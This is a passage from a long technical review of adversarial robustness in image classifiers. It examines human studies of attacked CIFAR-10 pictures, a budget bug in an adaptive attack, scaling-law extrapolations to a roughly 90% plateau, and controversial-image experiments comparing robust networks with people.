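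The small size of the pictures probably makes the problem worse, although the study can't show by how much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people label larger photographs from ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The photographs were altered with a geometric mask, and each person saw 25 at each difficulty level with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level, even though the mask was among the most effective attacks on some of the networks. But a geometric mask differs from a change computed on a robust network, so this result can't separate the effect of picture size from that of the attack. It does show that an attack can be effective against networks and still leave people able to label nearly all the pictures correctly.

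### Checking the study

Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged that having only three participants was a limitation. They offered more of the attacked pictures on request and put 25 online in the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where anyone can check whether they are as confusing as the team found them. Visitors label the attacked version of each picture and then the clean one, and the site adds their scores to a running average.

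However, readers can't use the quiz to check the figure of 727. It shows 25 of the pictures that defeated the network, too few to estimate what share are invalid even if the team chose them at random. In the introduction, visitors also read that such changes trick people, and see a horse that looks like a dog as an example. A useful repeat of the quiz would have participants with no connection to the project, a mix of attacked and untouched pictures, some pictures that the network classified correctly, and "none of these" as a possible answer.

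No independent team seems to have published a replication of the human study. The official code release, Bartoldson's *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), is for training the networks and fitting the scaling laws, and its description does not mention the human answers. The estimate that about 7% of the test set became invalid therefore depends on one study with three people.

### A house that looked like a road

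*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) described two more pictures that seemed to change class at 8/255. They came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of thumbnails in a hundred classes. The attack had changed a network's answer from "house" to "road" for one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Fort showed both at a lecture at EPFL in November 2024 and asked the audience to choose from a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong class as the network.

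This is weak evidence that the problem extends beyond one network and beyond CIFAR-10. Fort chose the two pictures, and the audience could not pick from all hundred classes. Dujmović and colleagues had found that restricting the choices can inflate people's agreement with a network. Fort also wrote that successful attacks on his network affected human perception "not infrequently", but he gave no count.

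The network was part of a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The defence makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and combines the predictions from many layers of one network. It doesn't need adversarial training. When an attacker starts from a blank picture and changes it to make the network predict "cat", cat-like features appear, so the defence seemed to rely on the same features that people use.

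In November 2024 Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that they had reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort found an error in their program. The program attacked each picture in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel value was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. One of the pictures he reproduced had a change of 83/255, more than ten times the limit.

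The researchers accepted the correction. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a corrected and retitled version of the report, thanked Fort for finding the error and gave new results at the proper budget. The defence still performed badly. On 100 test pictures from each dataset, its accuracy under attack was as follows:

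| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack | Strongest combination of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack overestimated the defence's robustness because the step that combined the layers' predictions hid the gradient an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with a simple average, attacked the modified network, and then tested the resulting images on the original defence. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to reduce the effect of the random noise.

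Fort had obtained a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 at the correct budget. This is compatible with the 13.6% because he used a stronger version of the defence that combined all 54 layers of the network, while Zhang and colleagues tested a version trained with the public code. Neither result depends on how people would label the attacked pictures.

Changed labels are unlikely to explain much of the defence's 78-point fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10. If about 7% of the pictures became invalid, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, they would account for less than a tenth of that fall. Zhang and colleagues also inspected some of the attacked pictures. A few changes were clearly meaningful, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog, but in other pictures they could see no such pattern.

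The same programming error could also undermine experiments with people. A change of 83/255 can make a picture unreadable, but the benchmark allows only 8/255, so people's failure to read that picture would not show where the human ceiling is at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final attacked pictures and using a separate program to test them against the original data and defence. A human study can use the same check to confirm that every picture is within the limit before anyone labels it.

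## A scaling curve that levels off near 90 per cent

The study with three colleagues and GPT-4 followed up a larger experiment, in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than two hundred networks to see how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of training data. The formula they fitted to the results levels off at about 90%, however large both become. People in the later study averaged 90.46%. The team thought the two numbers supported each other and that invalid images limited both people and networks.

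This kind of formula is called a scaling law. Researchers fit it to many inexpensive training runs and use it to predict the results of runs that are too expensive to carry out. The predictions are often good when they go only a little beyond the fitted runs. The 90% figure comes from extrapolating much further, and it depends on several choices unrelated to what the pictures show.

### The training runs

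All the networks were WideResNets, a common convolutional design with many filters in each layer, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the team trained on pictures from image generators, which can produce as many as needed. These generators start from noise and clean it up in steps, and fewer steps give a cruder picture. The team varied the generator and the number of steps to get seven levels of quality, with FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures the distance from real photographs, and 0 is a perfect match.

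For four of the seven levels, they trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million pictures, and for the other three they stopped at 30 million. Each network saw each picture about once, so a larger dataset meant new pictures.

Adversarial training made each step of these runs take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. An ordinary step takes about as much computation as running the network forwards three times. Each step here took about 27 forward runs' worth, with 21 for a ten-step PGD attack and six for updating the network. A whole run took about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images.

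The team scored each network on the CIFAR-10 test set after a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255. They recorded robust accuracy and also a loss, which has two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big)}_{\text{clean picture}} + \; 5 \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)}_{\text{effect of the attack}}$$

The first part of the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the correct label for the untouched picture $x$, and the second is low when the network's output barely changes on the attacked picture $x'$. The scaling law describes this mixed loss, which the team then converted to accuracy.

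### The formula and its constants

The fit behind the 90% figure has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B'}{D^{b}} + E', \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{e}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{z}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third, $E'$, is the irreducible loss, which stays however large both become. Hoffmann and colleagues had used the same three terms for language models in 2022, and Bartoldson and colleagues added the dependence on image quality. The fitted constants are

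$$A = 6.69,\quad B = 9.89,\quad E = 0.48,\quad a = 0.24,\quad b = 0.23,\quad e = 0.16,\quad z = -0.28.$$

Since $e$ is positive, worse pictures raise the floor. Since $z$ is negative, they also shrink the second term, which means that adding more of them achieves less. To get from loss to accuracy, the team drew a straight line through the results of the networks trained on the best pictures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

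For the record network from the human study, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training pictures and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives

$$L = \frac{6.69}{113.6} + \frac{7.53}{100.2} + 0.561 = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695,$$

and the line turns this into an accuracy of 73.6%. The same calculation for larger runs gives the rest of this table.

| Network and training pictures | Size term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Accuracy |
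|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 73.6% |
| Ten times the parameters and pictures | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0.639 | 77.8% |
| No limit on either, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| No limit on either, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The second row uses a hundred times as much computation as the first and gains about four points. With the best pictures the team had, accuracy would never pass 84%. Accuracy reaches 90% only in the last row, which assumes an unlimited supply of generated pictures that match real ones perfectly.

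Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human figure would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with such pictures, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. That is about 700 million times the computation the record network needed. If the computation is divided between parameters and pictures as the formula recommends, the network would have nearly 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion pictures. The published constants give such a network 88.7%, slightly below the human figure of 90.46%, which the formula never reaches because its limit is 89.8%. By either the estimate or the formula, making WideResNets larger is not a practical way to close the gap.

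### How well the formula forecasts

The formula predicts well at short range. The team fitted its constants to results from five of the seven image qualities, and it then matched the losses of networks trained on the other two. It also led to better training. According to the fits, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with about the same computation, beat it by roughly a percentage point.

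The record network is a further test of the formula, since it trained on five times as many pictures as any run in the fitted grid. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, almost exactly what the formula gives. The agreement is slightly less close than it looks, because the 73.71% is an AutoAttack score and the fitted accuracies come from PGD, which tends to give scores about one point higher. The network also trained on one real photograph for every seven generated ones, which may have helped.

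For pictures with an FID of 1.65, the formula gives about 56% for the smallest network on the smallest dataset and about 71% for the largest network on the largest dataset. The curve is therefore based on results between 56% and 71%, and it levels off nearly 19 points above the best of them.

The limit also assumes pictures better than any in the experiment, so it depends on the form chosen for the quality terms. That form can't be right everywhere, because for fewer than about 2.3 million training pictures it gives a lower loss with an FID of 1.65 than with perfect pictures. No dataset in the experiment was that small, so this doesn't harm the fit. But it shows that the quality terms are a convenient curve, and that extending them to an FID of 0 is partly a guess.

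### Three fits and three different limits

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in three ways and considered the conclusions similar. The fits give roughly the same recommended network size for a given amount of computation, but quite different values for the plateau.

The first fit has no floor at all. The team took the lowest loss that any run had reached for each amount of computation and fitted a power law, a curve that keeps falling towards zero. The second is the one described above. The third adds a bottleneck that makes low-quality pictures lose their value sooner, and the team introduced it because the second fitted poorly once the crudest pictures were included:

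$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \Big(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \mathrm{FID})^{k/b}\Big)^{b} + E + e\,\log(1+\mathrm{FID}).$$

Its floor for perfect pictures is 0.52 instead of 0.48. For real generators the floor is higher still, because the term with $Q$ remains as $D$ grows without limit. The next table uses the same line to convert all the published losses and constants to accuracy. The first column of figures is for $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times what the record network used.

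| Fit | Best real generators, $10^{25}$ operations | Best real generators, no limit | Perfect pictures, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (no floor) | 88% | no plateau | not modelled |
| Second | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Third | 79% | 79% | 87% |

In the first fit, a network trained on existing pictures reaches 88% and is still improving, while in the second, no network trained on those pictures can pass 84%. The two fits use similar training runs. The 88% comes from eight sizes of network trained on pictures with an FID of 1.76, and the second fit takes its main constants from the same eight sizes trained on pictures with an FID of 1.65. The fits differ mainly in whether the formula includes a constant that the loss can't go below.

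The second and third fits allowed that constant to be zero, but both gave a nonzero value, so the data favour a floor among formulas of that kind. But a curve with a floor can look nearly the same over a limited range as a slowly falling curve without one, so accuracies between 56% and 71% are weak evidence about which curve holds at 90%.

Even the two fits with a floor give limits for perfect pictures that differ by three points, and the human figure happens to be close to the higher one. If the team had put the third fit in their main chart, they would have been comparing a limit of 87% with a human figure of 90%.

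### From a loss to an accuracy

The straight line fits the results closely, accounting for 98% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.98). But it reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34 and would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so the real curve must bend somewhere below the losses the team observed. If the bend begins above 0.48, the limit isn't 90% and could be higher or lower.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack makes a smaller difference. People judged pictures made with AutoAttack, so the limit to compare with their accuracy is probably about 89%. The gap between the two attacks may vary with the design of the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), one design scored 73.5% under a 40-step PGD attack, while a version trained for twice as long scored only about 71% under AutoAttack.

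A more serious problem concerns what a loss of about 0.5 means. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with label smoothing, a common technique that keeps networks from becoming overconfident. Instead of telling the network that a picture is certainly a frog, the training target gives "frog" a probability of 91% and each of the other nine classes 1%. (This is the usual way to apply their setting of 0.1.) If the loss on the test set uses the same softened targets, it can't fall to zero. Its lowest possible value is

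$$-0.91 \ln 0.91 \;-\; 9 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \;=\; 0.50.$$

A network that gave exactly the softened probabilities for every picture, attacked or not, would reach this value and make no errors. Yet the straight line would convert its loss of 0.50 into an accuracy of 88%.

The fitted floors for perfect pictures are 0.48 and 0.52, on either side of 0.50. So if the test loss includes smoothing, the training targets alone could produce the whole plateau, even if every attacked picture still fitted its label. If the test loss uses plain labels, smoothing matters much less, because a network that had learned the smoothed targets perfectly would have a loss of $-\ln 0.91 = 0.09$, about a fifth of the fitted floors.

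Bartoldson and colleagues don't state which version of the loss they reported. The value of 0.48 is slightly too low for a smoothed loss, but a floor extrapolated this far could easily be off by 0.02. Anyone with the trained networks could find out in an afternoon by computing the loss both ways.

### Data, architecture and training method

If the floor is real, the training images clearly account for some of it. The second fit has a limit of 76% with training images at an FID of 6.79, 84% at an FID of 1.65, and 90% with perfect images, which have an FID of 0. The test photographs and the budget are the same in all three cases, so invalid test images can't explain the 14-point rise. At most they could explain the 10 points that remain at an FID of 0, where there are no measurements.

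Wu and colleagues show more directly how much the training data matters. They trained one transformer on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 57% with the CIFAR-10 training set alone and 74% with nine generated pictures for every real one. A researcher with only the real photographs might have seen scores level off below 60% and concluded that the attack was the cause.

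The constants also come from one family of networks, and a different design could have a different floor. Researchers had long regarded vision transformers, which use self-attention in place of convolution, as unsuited to robust training on small datasets. Wu and colleagues reported that a large vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. These figures are 1.3 and 2.1 points higher than those of Bartoldson's record network, even though Wu and colleagues reused generated images from an earlier project without improving them.

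It is hard to tell how much of this gain is due to the architecture, because Wu and colleagues also used a different optimiser (the rule for updating the network), stronger label smoothing and a lower weight on the second part of the loss. When they tested the optimiser on a WideResNet, it raised the score by only 0.1 points. Tripling the training time made a much bigger difference, raising their smaller transformer's score from 71.31% to 72.52%. The 74.97% came from their larger transformer after five times the usual training.

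The training method may also set a limit. The scaling study trained every network with the same ten-step attack and the same weight of 5 on the second part of the loss. That weight balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but in the transformer experiments lowering it from 5 to 3 raised both slightly. A scaling law fitted with one recipe can't show what another recipe would achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues accepted this about the compute that robustness requires, and called for better algorithms and architectures. They were less cautious about the plateau, which they said showed that perfect robustness is impossible.

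Invalid images might still contribute to the floor, but they don't by themselves stop a network from scoring 100%, since it can learn to keep the original label, as the best MNIST classifiers do. They would produce a plateau at the human figure only if networks misread the same pictures that people misread and made no other errors. The record network is still far from that, since people recognised the original class in most of the attacked pictures it got wrong. The 90.46% also includes ordinary slips by people on readable thumbnails, which a better network need not repeat. The match between the two numbers looks mostly like a coincidence.

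A direct test would be to attack networks of several sizes, have people remove the invalid images for each, and fit the curve again. If the floor disappeared, invalid images would be the cause. Bartoldson and colleagues filtered the images only for their record network, and one point is not enough to fit a curve.

### The records since then

The record has barely moved. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from April 2, 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first, with 73.71%. The leaderboard lists a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a method that takes this same network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. But an attack adapted to the method brought its accuracy down to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it was built on. The best well-tested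 robust accuracy is therefore about 26 points short of 100%.

The transformer that scored 74.97% was not on the leaderboard. It may well be the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier so far, but the MeanSparse scores are a reason to withhold judgment until someone has tested it with an attack designed for it. A plain adversarially trained network is less likely to fail such a test than one with an extra step that interferes with gradients.

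On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best AutoAttack score at 4/255 was about 59.6% in mid-2024. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues listed 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network from the leaderboard, and 62.3% for the best of the four classifiers they used.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has not improved much in two years, which is what the formula predicts at 74%, whatever the eventual limit. It gives only four more points for a hundred times the computation. Even the least favourable fit puts the plateau at 79% or higher, so the slow progress doesn't show that accuracy has reached it.

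### Other scaling studies

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already asked how much longer computing power could drive progress. The best CIFAR-10 score had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and many of the best networks were very large and came from well-funded industrial laboratories. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted scaling laws to robustness measured with AutoAttack and concluded that more computing power would not be enough on its own. Their laws had no term for the quality of the training images. Their work is not a fully independent check on the later study, because Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both.

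*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 study in which people labelled more than 93% of the masked photographs correctly, fitted curves for very different attacks, which used no classifier gradients and had no norm budget. The attacks included geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The study compared 36 existing ImageNet classifiers, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

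The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Averaged over all the attacks, it followed

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{training images}).$$

Ten times as much data lowers the rate by about three points. From 1.2 million images to 22 billion, the rate given by the formula falls from 36% to 23%. A similar fit for model size has a slope of about 13 points per tenfold increase. Larger models tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so some of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size.

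Because this formula is logarithmic, it reaches a success rate of zero at around $4 \times 10^{17}$ training images and then goes negative. A negative rate is impossible, so this curve too must level off at some point. Whether a scaling study reports a plateau depends a good deal on the formula it assumes.

The results also show that progress can be very slow even when the labels are correct. People had little trouble with the masked photographs (they were tested on only one of the mask attacks), so the classifiers' failures on them were nearly all real errors. Yet a tenfold increase in data reduced the average failure rate only slightly. How researchers chose the data often mattered more than how much they used. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an average success rate of 10.3%. Two versions of SigLIP, another family of image models, came close only with about 155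 times as much training data.

Training on the attack itself also helped. After three more rounds of training on photographs, half of them with a mask, a ResNet-50 became much more resistant to such masks. Networks trained this way coped with masks in new shapes but not in new colours.

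## Whether robust classifiers draw category boundaries where people do

Bartoldson and colleagues thought that the same images limited the accuracy of both robust networks and people. That would be more plausible if robust classifiers drew category boundaries in about the same places as people do. Attacks on robust networks often carry over to people, so the two are partly similar. But a change can push a picture towards "dog" for both a network and a person even if their boundaries for "dog" are in different places.

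Reznik and colleagues looked for such disagreements directly using controversial images, which are made so that two models put them in different classes. They generated these images for two robust ImageNet classifiers and asked people which class fitted each one better.

### Digits and thumbnails that split the models

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli*. Unlike an ordinary attack, it doesn't depend on the true label staying the same, because if one classifier detects only a 7 and another detects only a 3, at least one is wrong whatever the image shows. People need to look at the image only once, after the search finishes.

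For classifiers $A$ and $B$ and the classes 7 and 3, the score to be raised is essentially

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\},$$

which is high only when $A$ is confident of a 7 and $B$ is confident of a 3. (The full version also covers models that can report several classes at once.) The search started from random noise and could change any pixel.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digits and 100 ordinary ones, and sixty judged controversial and ordinary thumbnails. For each image, they rated each of the ten classes separately, so they could reject all ten. But the CIFAR-10 instructions told them that every picture contained hints of at least one class, after some people in a pilot had rejected everything that wasn't a natural photograph.

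When the search looked for images on which two ordinary networks disagreed, the result usually looked like nothing to people, even though both networks were confident. Kriegeskorte described this outcome in a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, saying that when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and both can be.

Adversarially trained networks did better. On CIFAR-10, the two in the study predicted people's ratings second best, behind a hybrid model that learns what pictures look like as well as how to label them. On MNIST, ABS, which Tramèr and colleagues also tested on their altered digits, predicted the ratings best. A network trained against L2 changes came fourth, while one trained against L-infinity changes was in the group that did significantly worse. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as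 the other participants' average did.

Such rankings warrant caution because a classifier can seem the most humanlike of its group on one kind of unusual image and do badly on another. ABS agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the digits altered within an L-infinity budget.

### A search through generated pictures

Images that split two robust networks often showed nothing recognisable when the search could alter any pixel. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is a network that turns a list of random numbers and a class label into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. Their procedure ran as follows:

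1. Choose two of the four robust classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L) and give each a target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Describe a picture by 130 numbers. The first 128 are BigGAN's random input, and the last two set how much of each target class goes into the mixture.
3. Draw 22 candidates, generate their pictures, and score each one with both classifiers.
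4. Shift the distribution of candidates towards the better ones and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The search minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\log f_1(A \mid x(u)) - \log f_2(B \mid x(u)),$$

where $x(u)$ is the picture made from the numbers $u$, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their own targets $A$ and $B$. The method (CMA-ES, an evolutionary search) uses no gradients, so a classifier can't escape it by hiding its gradient, as the defence that Zhang and colleagues broke had done against AutoAttack.

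The four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight classes (bird, frog, dog, lion, ship, plane and two land vehicles) form 56 ordered pairs of targets. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination and kept the three most controversial pictures, for a total of $6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$. Only 17 of these needed extra runs, so disagreements of this kind are easy to find.

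### Sixty people and two labels

Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 pictures, with no time limit, and each picture was judged by ten people. They chose one of two target classes, with no option for "neither", and marked the answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

The next table gives the share of people's individual answers that each classifier predicted on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree.

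| Classifier | Agreement with individual answers |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Guessing would predict 50% of the answers. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture predicted 85.0 to 86.8%, so people mostly agreed on which label was better. Among the answers that people marked as certain, the majority of the other participants predicted about 93% and the classifiers predicted 48 to 53%.

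People's agreement doesn't prove that they saw a lion or a race car. Dujmović and colleagues had shown that people's answers depend strongly on the labels on offer, and someone who sees neither object may still choose "race car" because of a patch of shiny red. Reznik and colleagues found some of the pictures easy to recognise and others hard to describe. Answers marked as certain are better evidence that people and classifiers disagree about what a picture shows.

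### An average that the design fixes

The figures in the table add up to exactly 200%, and their average of 50% says nothing about robust networks. Every answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers that the picture was made to split. There were 10,080 answers, and each classifier took part in half of the pictures, so if $a_i$ is the agreement of classifier $i$,

$$5{,}040\,(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4) = 10{,}080, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4} = \frac12.$$

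Any four classifiers would have averaged 50%, including four that almost always agree with people. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels, and each matches people on 95 of 100 pictures, with no mistakes in common. They disagree on exactly the ten pictures that one of them gets wrong, and each matches people on five of those. Testing them only on the pictures where they disagree therefore lowers each one's agreement with people from 95% to 50%.

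The average agreement over the four classifiers, weighted by each one's number of answers, also had to be 50% within any group of answers. That includes the pictures that all ten people labelled alike and the answers that people were certain of, where Reznik and colleagues stress that agreement stayed near chance.

Individual scores were free to vary. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers, with about as much noise as real people show, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%. The other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real data no classifier stood out, and people did not side significantly more with one classifier than the other in any of the six pairs. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the rest, but these scores can't measure how far all four are from people.

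The comparison with people's 85% is also uneven because the search targeted the classifiers, not the participants. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that a search aimed at one person might find pictures that this person sees differently from everyone else.

Test sets for language models have the same problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed test questions that were easy for a chosen model. Most models had scored between 80 and 90% on one set, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions.

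One of Reznik and colleagues' measures is free of the fixed average because it takes confidence into account. For each participant they gave every picture a signed number for the person's answer (from 1 for a guess to 3 for certainty, positive for one label and negative for the other) and another for the gap between the classifier's two scores. They replaced the sizes by ranks, kept the signs, and calculated

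$$\text{SRCS} = \frac{\bar r^{(m)} \cdot \bar r^{(h)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2},$$

where $\bar r^{(m)}$ and $\bar r^{(h)}$ are the signed ranks for the model and the human, and $n$ is the number of pictures. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two convolutional networks scored 0.148 and 0.102, significantly above zero, while the two transformers scored 0.074 and 0.021, which could be chance. The convolutional networks were therefore slightly surer of themselves on the pictures where people sided with them.

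### Classifiers that took no part in the search

It is fairer to test classifiers that were not used to make or choose the pictures, because the design does not force their scores towards 50%. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, excluding any closely related to the original four.

| Who is compared on the 1,008 pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two participants | 81.3% |
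| One of the 17 models and a participant | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 models | 67.2% |

The first two rows differ by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Both rows compare a single judge with a single person, which is fairer than comparing a model with a majority vote, where individual mistakes cancel out. The best of the 17 models agreed with participants 73.2% of the time and the worst 60.7%. The original four scored in the same range, 64.6 to 72.0%, when each was tested on pictures designed to make the other three disagree.

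Much of what the search exploited was therefore specific to the classifiers it targeted. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had found something similar in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They changed noise until it produced the same activity inside a network as a natural image. People often couldn't recognise the resulting images, and other networks tended to fail on the same ones.

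The 14-point gap is probably still slightly too large an estimate for generated pictures in general. All 17 models were trained on ImageNet for robustness, and some share a basic design with the four that the search targeted, so pictures that mislead one robust classifier are likely to mislead others. The selection also lowers the third row of the table, but 67.2% is still low enough that robust networks probably do not share a single set of boundaries that merely differs from the human one.

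### Agreement and robust accuracy

Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not increase significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or model size. Reznik and colleagues concluded that further gains on the leaderboard shouldn't be expected to bring classifiers closer to people by this measure. The evidence for that is thin, because a rank correlation across 17 models has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, and all 17 were already fairly robust (42 to 64% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack).

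Over a wider range the picture looks different. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero up to that of the record network. For each class they started from random noise and changed it until the network was more than 90% confident. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using

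$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, $d$ is 1, and if it is spread equally over all 3,072, $d$ is 3,072. Natural photographs of one class gave about 10, an ordinary network about 3,060 and the most robust networks about 250. Most of the images still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

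Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign that networks agree more with people as they become more robust, though even the best networks confidently accept far more images than people would. The numbers depend partly on the procedure. The starting noise already varies in every direction, so $d$ stays close to 3,072 if a network needs only a tiny change to become confident. Robust networks are also typically only 60 to 70% confident about test photographs they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold leaves out many ordinary pictures of the class.

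The two results are compatible. Adversarial training may bring a network closer to people than ordinary training does, even if differences among the strongest robust networks have little further effect.

### Generated pictures and attacked photographs

BigGAN generates pictures from scratch rather than altering photographs, so its pictures have no original label and no norm budget applies to them. Reznik and colleagues state that their results are not a failure of robustness as the benchmark defines it. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers close to the training photographs but doesn't directly constrain them further away, where these pictures lie. The study therefore can't show what share of images becomes invalid at 4/255 on ImageNet, let alone at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

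It does explain how attacks can carry over to people without the boundaries being the same. On the sheet of paper from earlier, the robust network's line might be slanted and sit a centimetre to the left of the line where people switch from 3 to 5. An attack that moves the dot far enough to the right crosses both lines, so the network and the person both change their answers. A dot that stops between the lines changes class only for the network, and a search for disagreements will find such dots however narrow the strip between the lines is.

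The experiments near photographs also suggest that a robust network's category boundary is usually closer to the photograph than people's is. Gaziv and colleagues needed about twice as large a change to mislead people as to mislead a robust network. In the CIFAR-10 study, people gave the same wrong answer as the record network on only about a tenth of the images that fooled it. So robust networks sometimes fail where people fail, but they are a poor substitute for people for deciding which attacked images no longer fit their label.

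Nobody seems to have run an experiment that combines the two lines of work. It would start from CIFAR-10 photographs, search within 8/255 for versions that two robust classifiers label differently, and let people choose among all ten classes or "none of these". The average score of those two classifiers would again mean little, so people would have to be compared with other robust networks.

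## Whether data or logic sets a ceiling

Robust networks and people often disagree about the boundaries between categories, so a network won't necessarily misclassify the same images that people do. It could even score higher on the benchmark than people by keeping labels that are no longer correct. A short argument gives the minimum number of such mistakes.

### The price of a high score

Let $u$ be the share of test images that have at least one class-changing image within the budget, meaning a permitted alteration that people would put in another class. Let $R$ be a classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which it outputs the original label everywhere within the budget. If $R$ and $u$ add up to more than 1, the two groups of images must overlap, and the overlap is at least

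$$R + u - 1.$$

Each image in the overlap has a permitted altered version $x'$ that people assign to a new class but the classifier still assigns to the old one. The classifier is therefore wrong about $x'$, regardless of how it was trained.

| Pictures and budget | $R$ | $u$ | $R + u - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, deceptive images only | 0.737 | 0.028 | below zero |
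| CIFAR-10, 8/255, all invalid images | 0.737 | 0.073 | below zero |

Both MNIST values of $R$ come from certified networks, and both values of $u$ come from digits that one of the researchers redrew by hand. At 0.4, the certified network that Tramèr and colleagues tested must misclassify an altered version of roughly three-quarters of the test digits. Because there were only 50 hand-made digits, sampling error alone means $u$ could be between about 76% and 94%, and the forced error rate between 63% and 81%.

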